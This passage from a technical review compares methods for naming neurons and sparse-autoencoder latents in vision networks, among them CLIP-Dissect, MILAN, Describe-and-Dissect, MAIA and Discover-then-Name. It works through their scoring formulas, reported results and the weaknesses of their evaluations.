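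| Function | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy, Broden images | Accuracy, ImageNet validation images | Accuracy, ImageNet and Broden together | Mean closeness to class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 0.453 |

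SoftWPMI is the most accurate, and Oikarinen and Weng used it for their other experiments. Its lead is largest when the probe images differ from the network's training images.

### SoftWPMI by hand

Suppose there are three images and two candidate words, with invented numbers. Each factor is 1 + w(p − 1).

| Image | Membership w | Probability of word A | Factor for A | Probability of word B | Factor for B |
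|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Product | | | 0.315 | | 0.375 |

Before the correction, word B has a higher value than word A (0.375 versus 0.315). If A has a prior of 0.10 and B has a prior of 0.30, then with λ = 1 the corrected scores are log(0.315 / 0.10) = 1.15 for A and log(0.375 / 0.30) = 0.22 for B, so the unit gets label A.

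Word B fits image 3 very well, but the unit does not respond to that image, which is evidence that B is too broad. Image 3 still had no influence on this result, because an image with membership 0 contributes a factor of 1 for every word. Images that the unit does not respond to therefore never count against a broad label. B lost only because it also fits the strongest images of other units. If both priors had been 0.10, B would have won. Mask overlap does penalise broad labels, because every part of a concept that the unit misses makes the union larger. Rank reorder can also penalise them, as in the example above, where most of the distance came from a high word score on an image with an activation of zero.

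In the experiments, the membership w falls linearly from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. Each image's factor is at least 1 − w, so one badly fitting image can multiply the product by no less than 0.002 if it ranks first, or 0.03 if it ranks hundredth. Plain WPMI has no such limit, so a single badly fitting image can rule out the right word.

With 20,000 words, the average probability p is 0.00005, far below (1 − w)/w, so the logarithm of each factor is approximately log(1 − w) + wp/(1 − w). The first term is the same for every word, which makes SoftWPMI behave almost like a weighted sum of CLIP's probabilities. The weight w/(1 − w) is 499 for the strongest image and about 32 for the hundredth.

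### Units with known answers

The next table shows how the labels of ResNet-50's final-layer units change with the probe images and the vocabulary. Both scores measure how close a label is to the true class name, one using CLIP's text encoder and the other using mpnet.

| Method | Probe images | Vocabulary | Closeness, CLIP | Closeness, mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.693 | 0.295 |
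| MILAN | ImageNet validation | free text | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | Broden | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 3,000 words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 10,000 words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |
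| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.730 | 0.366 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.741 | 0.395 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation and Broden | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.523 |

CLIP-Dissect beats both baselines in every row, but its scores depend heavily on the vocabulary. With the same images and units, mpnet closeness rises from 0.416 to 0.975 when the exact class names replace the 3,000 common words. Nobody knows the right list for a hidden unit in advance, so the rows with common words better indicate what a user would get.

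Oikarinen and Weng also labelled the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. For 267 of the layer's 365 units, the class name is among Broden's concepts, so both methods could choose it. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 155 of these units (58.05%) and Network Dissection for 117 (43.82%), although only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations. However, a final-layer unit gives one number per image, so Network Dissection could not use the location of activations here.

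CLIP-Dissect can find a label that fits none of the probe images, so a label can name something nobody has seen the unit respond to. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but with its pictures as probe images, the method labeled 46 of 118 dog units with the right breed and 22 of 59 bird units with the right species. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Mask overlap can't do this, because a concept missing from the images has an IoU of zero.

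Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that this kind of test covers only output units. An output layer is also an unusually easy case because it has exactly one unit per class, training has pushed each unit towards a nameable concept, and every class has the same number of validation images. None of this holds for hidden neurons or sparse latents.

### Hidden units

For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge whether each label described the ten images that activated the unit most strongly. They drew 50 random units from each of five layers in each of two networks. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The mean over all 500 units was 0.655, often quoted as a 65.5% match rate, but some of that score comes from "maybe" answers. A later study on Mechanical Turk covered up to 200 units per layer, with three raters per unit and a scale from 1 to 5.

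| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, Mechanical Turk (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, Mechanical Turk (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (earliest) | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 (latest) | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

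Mechanical Turk raters gave the labels an average score of 3.57, about one point higher than the 2.61 for words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The raters saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking and found that the labels of the most interpretable units fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed something else. Labels for colours fitted these wider ranges better than labels for objects did.

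CLIP-Dissect also reports a test of how well the labels predict a network's output. The guess for each image was the class whose name was closest to the label of the hidden unit that contributed most to the network's predicted class. This guess was correct for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection labels and 2.31% with MILAN labels. Low accuracy is expected because the most important unit may not represent the class itself, but this limitation applies to all three methods.

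The early layers' high ratings hide some labelling errors. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the method sometimes gives low-level units labels that are too abstract. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labelled one unit "underwater" that probably detects blue, and another "zebra" that probably detects stripes. It also missed that a third unit responded to white backgrounds. Underwater photographs are nearly always blue, so "underwater" and "blue" both fit the first unit's top images, and CLIP receives no information about which pixels activated the unit. A rater who sees ten underwater scenes may well accept "underwater", and human annotators had made the same mistake.

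The labels also depend on which images are in the probe set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) randomly resampled the probe images 100 times with replacement and relabelled neurons of a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect produced a wider range of words, including abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan et al. suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where in the image a neuron activates. The vocabulary probably contributes too, since CLIP-Dissect's word list has many more near-synonyms to switch between than Broden does.

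One safeguard is to discard labels with low similarity. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off of 0.16. Evaluators gave labels above it a mean score of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for those below. By this standard, 69.7% of the units in ResNet-18 and 77.8% in ResNet-50 were interpretable. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, a score of 0.16 means only that the word's product is 17% higher than its average across the layer. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the same code to the neurons of vision transformers and also sets thresholds, which average 0.17 over CLIP's layers.

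### What changes for a sparse latent

CLIP-Dissect can label both whole-image and patch-level latents, but its published settings assume that every unit has 100 meaningful top images.

The latent in the earlier example is active on about 21 of 10,000 probe images, so the other 79 places would go to images that don't activate it, chosen by how the software breaks ties. Under the weights above, these images would carry about 48% of the total weight, so that share of the evidence for the label would be unrelated to the latent.

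More probe images help. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the same latent would be active about 107 times and could fill all 100 places. But a latent ten times rarer would be active on only 11 images, leaving about 64% of the weight on images where it is inactive. Resampling the probe images would reveal some of these weak labels. If a latent is active on a single probe image, about 37% of the resamples in Yan and colleagues' procedure will omit that image, and any label from those resamples will be arbitrary.

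Setting the membership of silent images to zero seems an easy fix, since they would then contribute a factor of 1. This makes the label depend only on images that activate the latent, although with two or three such images many words will fit equally well. It also breaks the prior, which Oikarinen and Weng estimate by averaging the products of all the units in the layer:

p(t) ≈ (1/|C|) Σ_j Π_x [1 + w_j(x)(p(t | x) − 1)]

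C is the set of units, and w_j(x) is the membership of image x for unit j. For neurons, every product has 100 factors below 1. If images that don't activate a latent were left out of its product, a latent with one active image would have only one such factor, and each further active image would multiply the product by roughly 0.03 or less, so the rarest latents would dominate the average. A dead latent, which has no active images, would have a product of 1 for every word. Even a few dead latents would make the prior almost the same for all words, which would remove the correction. Anyone who changes the memberships would have to leave out dead latents and put the remaining products on a common scale, for example by taking the mean logarithm over each latent's active images.

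Even with the original memberships, the prior makes each label depend on the rest of the dictionary. In the worked example, label A scored highest with a prior of 0.10. Suppose a larger dictionary split A's concept over many latents and raised A's prior to 0.30. A's score would drop to log(0.315 / 0.30) = 0.05, below B's 0.22, and the latent would get label B although neither its activations nor the images had changed. A dictionary with hundreds of dog latents would push their labels away from "dog" towards words that fit fewer of those latents. The resulting labels may be usefully specific, such as breeds, or just odd. Neurons in a layer affect one another's labels in the same way, but the network fixes the set of neurons, whereas a researcher chooses the size and type of a dictionary.

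The four similarity functions may also rank differently for latents. Cosine probably failed because of weak responses on thousands of images, and a sparse latent has far fewer of these. Images where the latent is zero add nothing to its dot product with a word's scores, but they still add to the length of the word's column, so a word that scores highly on them has a lower cosine similarity. Cosine could therefore penalise broad labels where SoftWPMI does not. Comparing the functions on latents with known concepts would settle this.

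### A dictionary of 65,536 labelled latents

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect with SoftWPMI to a whole SAE dictionary, which they describe as the method's first use with SAEs. Rao and colleagues had earlier used CLIP-Dissect to name the CLIP neurons that served as a baseline for their SAE latents. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 22 of a CLIP image encoder, using ImageNet. They treated each latent's similarity score as a measure of its interpretability, and the mean score was 0.154.

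They then counted how many words from each of five vocabularies became the label of at least one latent. Two earlier projects, VLG-CBM and DECIDER, compiled concepts related to ImageNet's classes.

| Vocabulary | Words | Words used as a label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
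| Common English, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the SAE fails to represent 27% to 45% of the ImageNet-related concepts. The counts are weak evidence for this. Each latent gets only its highest-scoring word, so a word can go unused because a near-synonym always scored slightly higher, and longer lists contain more near-synonyms. Many common English words also describe nothing visible. The 96.3% for Broden may be too high, because every latent gets a word however low its score. There are about 55 latents per Broden concept, so a concept can be counted because of a single poor match.

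The scores also depend on the model that produces them. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the labelling model with six other CLIP-like models, the mean score for the same latents ranged from 0.176 to 0.220. The original labelling model, which was also the CLIP model whose latents they were labelling, gave the lowest mean, 0.154, so using one network in both roles did not inflate the score. But a fixed cut-off such as 0.16 would reject the average latent under that model and accept it under the other six.

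Dead latents are another complication. The Matryoshka SAE had only 4, while a TopK SAE of the same size had 52,965 and a BatchTopK SAE had 56,899. The latter two had slightly higher mean scores, at 0.162 and 0.158. If these means include dead latents, then labels based entirely on arbitrary images scored about as well as real ones. If the means exclude dead latents, the TopK figure describes only 12,571 live latents, far fewer than in the Matryoshka SAE. Dead latents also supply 81% of the products behind the TopK dictionary's priors if they are kept in the layer average. If the software breaks ties the same way each time, all of these dead latents would have the same 100 images, and words that happened to fit those images would score lower for every live latent.

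Latents with low label scores can matter more to an SAE's reconstruction than latents with high scores. Kulkarni and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Removing latents with below-average scores raised the error about 3 to 11 times as much as removing those with above-average scores, depending on how well the latents could steer a language model's output. Keeping only latents with high CLIP-Dissect scores would therefore make the dictionary easier to read but would remove latents that contribute heavily to the reconstruction.

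Kulkarni and colleagues' own remedy was to remove more than half of the latents and add new units trained to reproduce CLIP's scores for chosen concepts. The new units had a mean score of 0.323, compared with 0.238 for the retained latents. A high score is expected because CLIP provided both the training target and the test. The team used a different CLIP model for each, and the improved dictionary also scored higher than the original under all the other models they tried. However, these models learned from images and text in much the same way and may share CLIP's mistakes.

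## Labels written by a captioning or language model

A model that generates text can describe units that Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect cannot, because those methods choose each label from a list. Examples are a unit that responds to the top edges of horizontal objects and one that responds to grass only when an animal is nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which writes a short phrase for each unit. Later methods replaced its purpose-built captioning model with general language models, and some now describe sparse latents.

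### How MILAN writes a label

MILAN represents a unit by the 15 probe images that activate it most. A mask on each image marks the region where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. The task is to describe what these regions have in common. Ordinary captioning data sets are little help because each caption describes the whole scene in a single image.

Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units in a data set called MILANNOTATIONS. The units come from seven networks: AlexNet and ResNet-152 classifiers, each trained once on ImageNet and once on images of places; two versions of BigGAN, which generates images; and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 images for each unit, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised those regions in one sentence. Three people described each unit, producing about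 60,000 descriptions.

Two models are trained on these descriptions. The first is a captioning model that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for the set of masked images E. It passes each image through a fixed image classifier, takes features from five depths to capture both textures and objects, and sums them over the masked region to get one vector per image. A small recurrent network then writes the description word by word, weighting the 15 vectors separately for each word.

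The second model never receives an image. It is a language model trained only on the text of the descriptions, and it estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidates that are likely under the captioning model and keeps the one with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

CLIP-Dissect's WPMI has the same form. The prior is what makes a label specific. Take a unit that responds to grass near animals, with three candidate descriptions and invented probabilities:

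| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −1.52 | 1.61 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.06 | 0.00002 | −2.81 | −0.65 | 8.01 |
| "grass animals patches green" | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | −9.21 | −5.07 | 11.51 |

Without the prior (λ = 0), "grass" scores highest because it is the most likely description. At full strength (λ = 1), the ungrammatical string scores highest because it is so rare. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full objective produces disfluent text because it penalizes common words such as "the", so they set λ to 0.2. At that setting, a description that is a thousand times rarer than another can outscore it if it is no more than about four times less likely given the images.

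### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one network and compared its labels for the remaining network with the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings. On their scale, unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Held-out network | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Annotators with one another |
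|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The prior helps on all four networks, although by only 0.01 on the last. The final column shows that MILAN's labels match human descriptions more closely than those descriptions match one another. Part of the gap may come from how the score combines three human descriptions. A short, general phrase can also be fairly close to three very different descriptions, so a high score does not necessarily mean an accurate label.

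As a control, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 ResNet-152 units on which at least two annotators roughly agreed. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, they report that this constant label scored 0.786 against the human descriptions by cosine similarity in CLIP's text space, higher than their own method (0.777), MILAN (0.770) and CLIP-Dissect (0.739). It also came first on average by BERTScore and by mpnet similarity. They concluded that MILANNOTATIONS should not serve as ground truth for comparing methods.

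MILAN's labels also get worse on networks it wasn't trained on. When Hernandez and colleagues trained and tested it on different units of the same network, BERTScore averaged 0.42 over six networks, but it fell to an average of 0.32 over seven tests in which the networks differed in architecture, training images or task. The score was 0.34 when MILAN was trained on convolutional networks and tested on the vision transformer, and lowest, at 0.27, when it was trained on image generators and tested on classifiers. Across these tests MILAN used about 1,000 different words and averaged 2.7 words per label, while the annotators used 4,600 and averaged 4.5.

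Some labels are plainly wrong. The captioning model labeled a unit "noodle dishes" that people described as responding to yellow and green animals, food and instruments, apparently because it mistook brass instruments for noodles. It labeled a unit that people described as "sea life" "similar color patterns", and it labeled a unit for crowds "athletes", which describes the context instead of the highlighted region. One DINO unit's label starts with a sewer cover and then repeats "text on a sign" until it reaches the model's 15-step limit.

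Bai and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human descriptions. For each class in a data set, they picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest to the class name. They then measured the chance that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image of another class does, so guessing gives 0.5. MILAN's labels scored 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on both CIFAR-100 and Places365. Bai and colleagues' labels scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.71 on the same three data sets. This is better evidence than text similarity because it depends on the unit's response to whole data sets. It suggests that MILAN's labels are informative but often too general to find the right unit.

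### Auditing and editing with MILAN's labels

Hernandez and colleagues describe the agreement scores as a sanity check and argue that labels should be judged by their usefulness in applications. In one application, they searched for units that respond to faces in twelve classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet after blurring its faces to protect privacy. Using MILAN's labels, they found 142 face units among those examined in these networks, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet. Blurring had therefore reduced the number of face units without eliminating them, and several seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces. The researchers inspected the flagged units by hand, so this result does not depend on the labels being precise, but the search could still miss face units that MILAN labelled as something else.

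In a second application, the team used MILAN's labels to edit a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training images. Accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Someone without such images would not know when to stop removing units, but using ordinary validation images to decide led to the removal of 8 units and still raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

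This experiment is the best evidence for MILAN because it included a control. The team had ranked the text units by how little their removal reduced ordinary validation accuracy. For the control, they ranked all units the same way, ignoring the labels, and removing units then gained less than one point. So the labels did carry information about what the units contribute. However, the experiment only required MILAN to distinguish text from everything else, so it provides little evidence about whether MILAN gets finer details right.

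### Replacing the captioning model

MILAN's captioning model learned both vision and language from a small set of descriptions. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) instead kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a translation network, which turns feature vectors from a vision network into ten vectors. The language model treats these as the start of a text and continues it with a description.

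For most of their experiments, they trained on three million captioned web images. Each caption describes a whole image, but they wanted descriptions of a single location in a single layer, so during training they averaged the features over a random subset of locations and supplied a random subset of layers. Leaving out layers mattered most. Without this step, the model's captions from one layer were almost useless, scoring 4.7 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions. The model scored 75.9 when both locations and layers were randomly left out during training.

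This version describes everything that a layer encodes at one location, not individual units. To label units, Dani and colleagues retrained the system, known as DeViL, on MILANNOTATIONS and averaged its input over each unit's 15 masked images. Its mean BERTScore over Hernandez and colleagues' 13 generalisation tests was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, a captioning system not designed for interpretability, reached 0.381 with the same training. DeViL leads ClipCap more clearly on CIDEr (33.7 against 25.1), but both metrics measure similarity to the same noisy descriptions on which "depictions" scores so well.

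Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, does not use the annotations at all. It combines three existing models:

1. Find the most active regions of a unit's top images, crop them, and add the crops to the probe images. Take the images and crops that activate the unit most.
2. Caption each one with BLIP, an image captioning model. Ask GPT-3.5 to summarise what most of the captions have in common, and collect five candidate labels.
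3. Generate ten images for each candidate with Stable Diffusion, run all 50 through the network, and check which candidate's images activate the unit most.

The final score in step 3 multiplies two numbers. The first reflects how highly a candidate's five best images rank among the 50, and the second is the CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the unit's original top images. The second number doesn't measure how the unit responds to the generated images, so it can favour a candidate that describes an irrelevant background.

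Mechanical Turk workers saw each unit's ten top images and rated four labels from 1 to 5. They also chose the best one.

| Method | ResNet-50, mean rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best | ResNet-18, mean rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
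| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

The lead is large, but the images shown were those with the highest average activation, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. In a smaller study, the mean rating was 3.84 without step 3 and 3.97 with it, so most of the quality comes from the captions and their summary.

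Free text has no clear advantage on output units, where the right answer is a class name. Describe-and-Dissect's labels had an mpnet similarity of 0.459 to the class names, compared with 0.279 for MILAN's. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.523 with the 20,000 common English words and the same probe images. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because a word list can contain the class name. That objection is fair for a list made for the purpose, but weaker for a list of common words. Free text probably helps most in hidden layers, where one word is often not enough to describe a unit.

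More expressive text also makes it easier to describe more than a unit detects. One first-layer unit responded to blue crops, and the uncropped images brought out an "aquatic" concept, which Bai and colleagues count as an improvement. This looks like CLIP-Dissect's mistake with "underwater", because a unit so early in a network is unlikely to detect anything aquatic.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

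Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates once, on a fixed number of generated images. MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) gives a multimodal language model control of the whole investigation. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes it as an agent that repeatedly designs and runs experiments on a unit before settling on a description. In principle, this addresses the "aquatic" problem. An agent whose candidate label is "blue" could test a blue car and an underwater scene with little blue, then revise the label according to the activations.

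MAIA depends heavily on the model that runs it. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, the first attempt produced no description for about 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 vision transformer neurons, and the researchers had to repeat those runs. Open models worked poorly as replacements because they failed to write working code, lost track of the images in long prompts, or accepted only one image at a time.

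The main obstacle for sparse autoencoders is the number of latents to label. *AnyBottle* calls MAIA impractical for a dictionary of thousands of latents but practical once a selection step has left only a handful. Even Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per unit on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take more than a week.

### Multimodal models that describe latents

In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to a sparse dictionary. They trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents, 256 of them active per token, on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a language model that also accepts images. The latents therefore come from the language model's processing of image tokens, not from the vision encoder.

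In one study, researchers averaged each latent's activation over an image's 576 patches and took the five images with the highest averages from a pool of 46,684. They blacked out all but the most active patches and prompted a larger model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, for a short description of what the remaining regions shared. They instructed the model to answer "Unable to produce descriptions" if there was no meaningful pattern or only a few scattered spots were visible. Some of the labels name things that no ordinary word list would contain, such as the word "Barcelona" on street signs.

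To score each label, Zhang and colleagues used a small language model to shorten it to a noun phrase and two segmentation models to mark everything in the image that matched the phrase. They then computed the IoU between this mask and the latent's active region. Over a subset of 5,000 latents, the mean IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for five random images. The mean CLIP score between label and image was 23.6, compared with 18.2.

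The random baseline is too easy to beat. A sparse latent is barely active on a random image, and the image seldom shows the labelled object, so the IoU would be close to zero whatever the label. A baseline that gave each latent another latent's label, and scored that label on the original five images, would test the wording. The scores also come from the same five images that produced the label, so they don't drop if the latent responds to something else on its sixth image.

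Two experts compared 60 labels with the highlighted regions and accepted 75%, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of a larger sample. The experts' acceptance rate was 95% for materials but only 60% for parts and for colours, with ten labels per category. If GPT-4o generally accepts more labels than experts would, using one model to check another's labels will overstate their quality.

A label that fits the images can still be incomplete for a latent inside a language model. When Zhang and colleagues raised the activation of a latent that responded to chairs in images, the model generated a story about a chairman. A latent for keys led to a story about analytical software. The descriptions came only from image patches, so they could not include the words also associated with these latents.

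*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adds a check on new examples. A model sees up to five top-activating pairs of image and text and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". In a second prompt, it must sort held-out strong examples from random ones using only that description. The sorting is scored by F1, which is high only if the description fits most of the strong examples and few of the random ones. In early results, F1 rose by about 0.2 when attention heatmaps were added to the images to show the model where to look. A label that is too broad can still score well against random examples. For a latent that responds only to chairs, "furniture" would score well as long as few of the random images showed other furniture.

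### Free text for sparse latents

Unlike CLIP-Dissect's labels, generated labels do not depend on the rest of the dictionary. MILAN's prior depends only on how people describe units, and neither Describe-and-Dissect nor Zhang and colleagues' pipeline has such a prior.

All of these methods except MAIA still start from a few top-activating images. Sparsity makes this less of a problem when the probe set is small, but the advantage shrinks as the set grows. With 10,000 probe images, MILAN's 15 would be most of the roughly 21 that activate the latent in the earlier example, but only a tiny share of those that activate a neuron with thousands of responses. With 50,000 images, the 15 would be about 14% of those that activate the latent, and the five in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline would be less than 5%.

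Very rare latents have the opposite problem, because the few images that activate them usually share many things by accident. The labels "terriers", "dogs indoors" and "animals on furniture" all fit three photographs of terriers on sofas equally well. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* similarly notes that a "dog" latent may stand for dogs in general, a breed or even an action.

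Masks can help choose between such descriptions, but only for patch-level latents. Black masks can also cause errors when context matters. If a latent responded to grass near animals, Zhang and colleagues' masks would hide the animals, and the description would probably be "grass". Heatmaps avoid this because they leave the rest of the image visible.

The more serious risk is that a fluent model will produce a description for any set of images, even unrelated ones. When a unit has no clear theme, Describe-and-Dissect gives generic labels such as "patterned items". Its prompt asks for a concept that covers "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities and gives the model no option to decline. The *Multimodal Model Diffing* prompt forbids hedging. A description of five unrelated pictures can therefore be worded as confidently as one of five zebras, and a dictionary with many dead or incoherent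 latents would still receive a full set of plausible labels.

CLIP-Dissect also labels such latents, but it gives each label a similarity score that can reveal a weak match. A generated sentence has no such score unless the method adds one, as MILAN does with its wpmi. Zhang and colleagues help by letting the model decline to give a description, but they do not test how often it declines when it should. One could measure this by inserting sets of randomly chosen, randomly masked images and counting how many sets receive a description. A latent with two clear themes needs a different remedy, such as PRISM, which can give each unit several descriptions.

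*Interpretability Transfer* reuses labels from text instead of describing images. It takes a language model whose text SAE is already labelled and retrains the layer that passes image tokens to the model, so that the SAE can reconstruct those tokens. An image patch of a dog should then activate a latent already labelled "dog". On average, this more than tripled the rate at which the labels of the most active latents matched something in the image. It also avoids relabelling, which the researchers estimate would take about half a million requests to a language model for the dictionaries of one small language model. But the retraining changes the image tokens, so the labels describe the adjusted system and cannot be used to determine what the latents of an existing vision network represent.

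## Names read from a latent's decoder vector or its response to text

Mask overlap, CLIP-Dissect and captioning models all start from images that activate a unit, but one can name the latents of an SAE trained on CLIP's final image embeddings without any probe images. Each latent's decoder vector lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can look up the word whose embedding is nearest. Rao and colleagues introduced this rule in Discover-then-Name. If a network's units respond to text as well as images, one can also name a unit after the words that activate it most.

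### From decoder vector to word

Rao and colleagues trained their main SAE on the output of a CLIP ResNet-50, using CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, and the dictionary has 8,192 latents. Naming a latent takes three steps:

1. Encode the 20,000 most common English words with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vector p and each word's embedding t_w.
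3. Give the latent the word with the highest value:

   name = arg max_w cos(p, t_w)

The formula in Discover-then-Name has arg min, which would pick the least similar word. This must be a misprint, because the text describes picking the closest word, and *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule with arg max.

The rule depends on the SAE having split CLIP's embeddings into separate concepts. If it has, an image that contained only one concept would activate only one latent, and its reconstruction would point along that latent's decoder vector. CLIP's training places an image close to its caption, so the decoder vector should resemble the embedding of a word expected in the caption.

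Naming the whole dictionary takes about 164 million cosines, which one matrix multiplication can compute. Rare latents are harder for CLIP-Dissect to name, but not for this method, because their decoder vectors can be compared with words as easily as any others. The method also has no prior that makes one latent's name depend on the rest of the dictionary. But a dead latent has a decoder vector too, so it gets a name even though no image activates it.

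A name read from the decoder vector can be wrong about which images activate the latent, because the encoder determines when it activates. Training relates the encoder and decoder but doesn't make them identical. If feature absorption kept a general "dog" latent from activating on terriers, its decoder vector could still be closest to "dog", and a reader would wrongly expect the latent to respond to terriers. Rao and colleagues show the opposite error, where the latent named "plane" activates on a picture of an airport terminal. They expect such cases wherever CLIP has learned to associate two things that often occur together.

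### Ratings from people and annotated attributes

Rao and colleagues show top images from four data sets for latents with names such as "turquoise", "striped", "fog" and "smiling". The "asleep" latent responds to sleeping animals of different species. These examples show the method at its best, because the researchers picked them from latents whose decoder vectors were especially close to their names.

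The user study covered a wider range. The researchers sorted the latents by the cosine between each decoder vector and its name, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they drew nine of the 1,024 coordinates of the CLIP embedding, three each from high, middle and low groups, and named them with CLIP-Dissect. Each of the 22 participants saw a unit's name beside twelve images, the unit's top four from each of three data sets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared an understandable concept and whether the name described it.

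The latents scored higher than the coordinates on both questions. Their consistency fell as the cosine fell, and the low-cosine group did poorly, which suggests that some latents have no concept to name. Some consistent latents also had inaccurate names.

The first result supports the latents themselves, since people can judge whether twelve images belong together regardless of the name. The second is harder to interpret because the latents and coordinates were different kinds of unit and were also named by different methods. Applying the nearest-word rule to the coordinates too would have made the comparison closer, and it would have been easy, since the cosine between a word's embedding and a coordinate axis is just the word's value on that coordinate. With only 15 latents and nine coordinates, the study also provides little evidence of how common good names are in the full dictionary.

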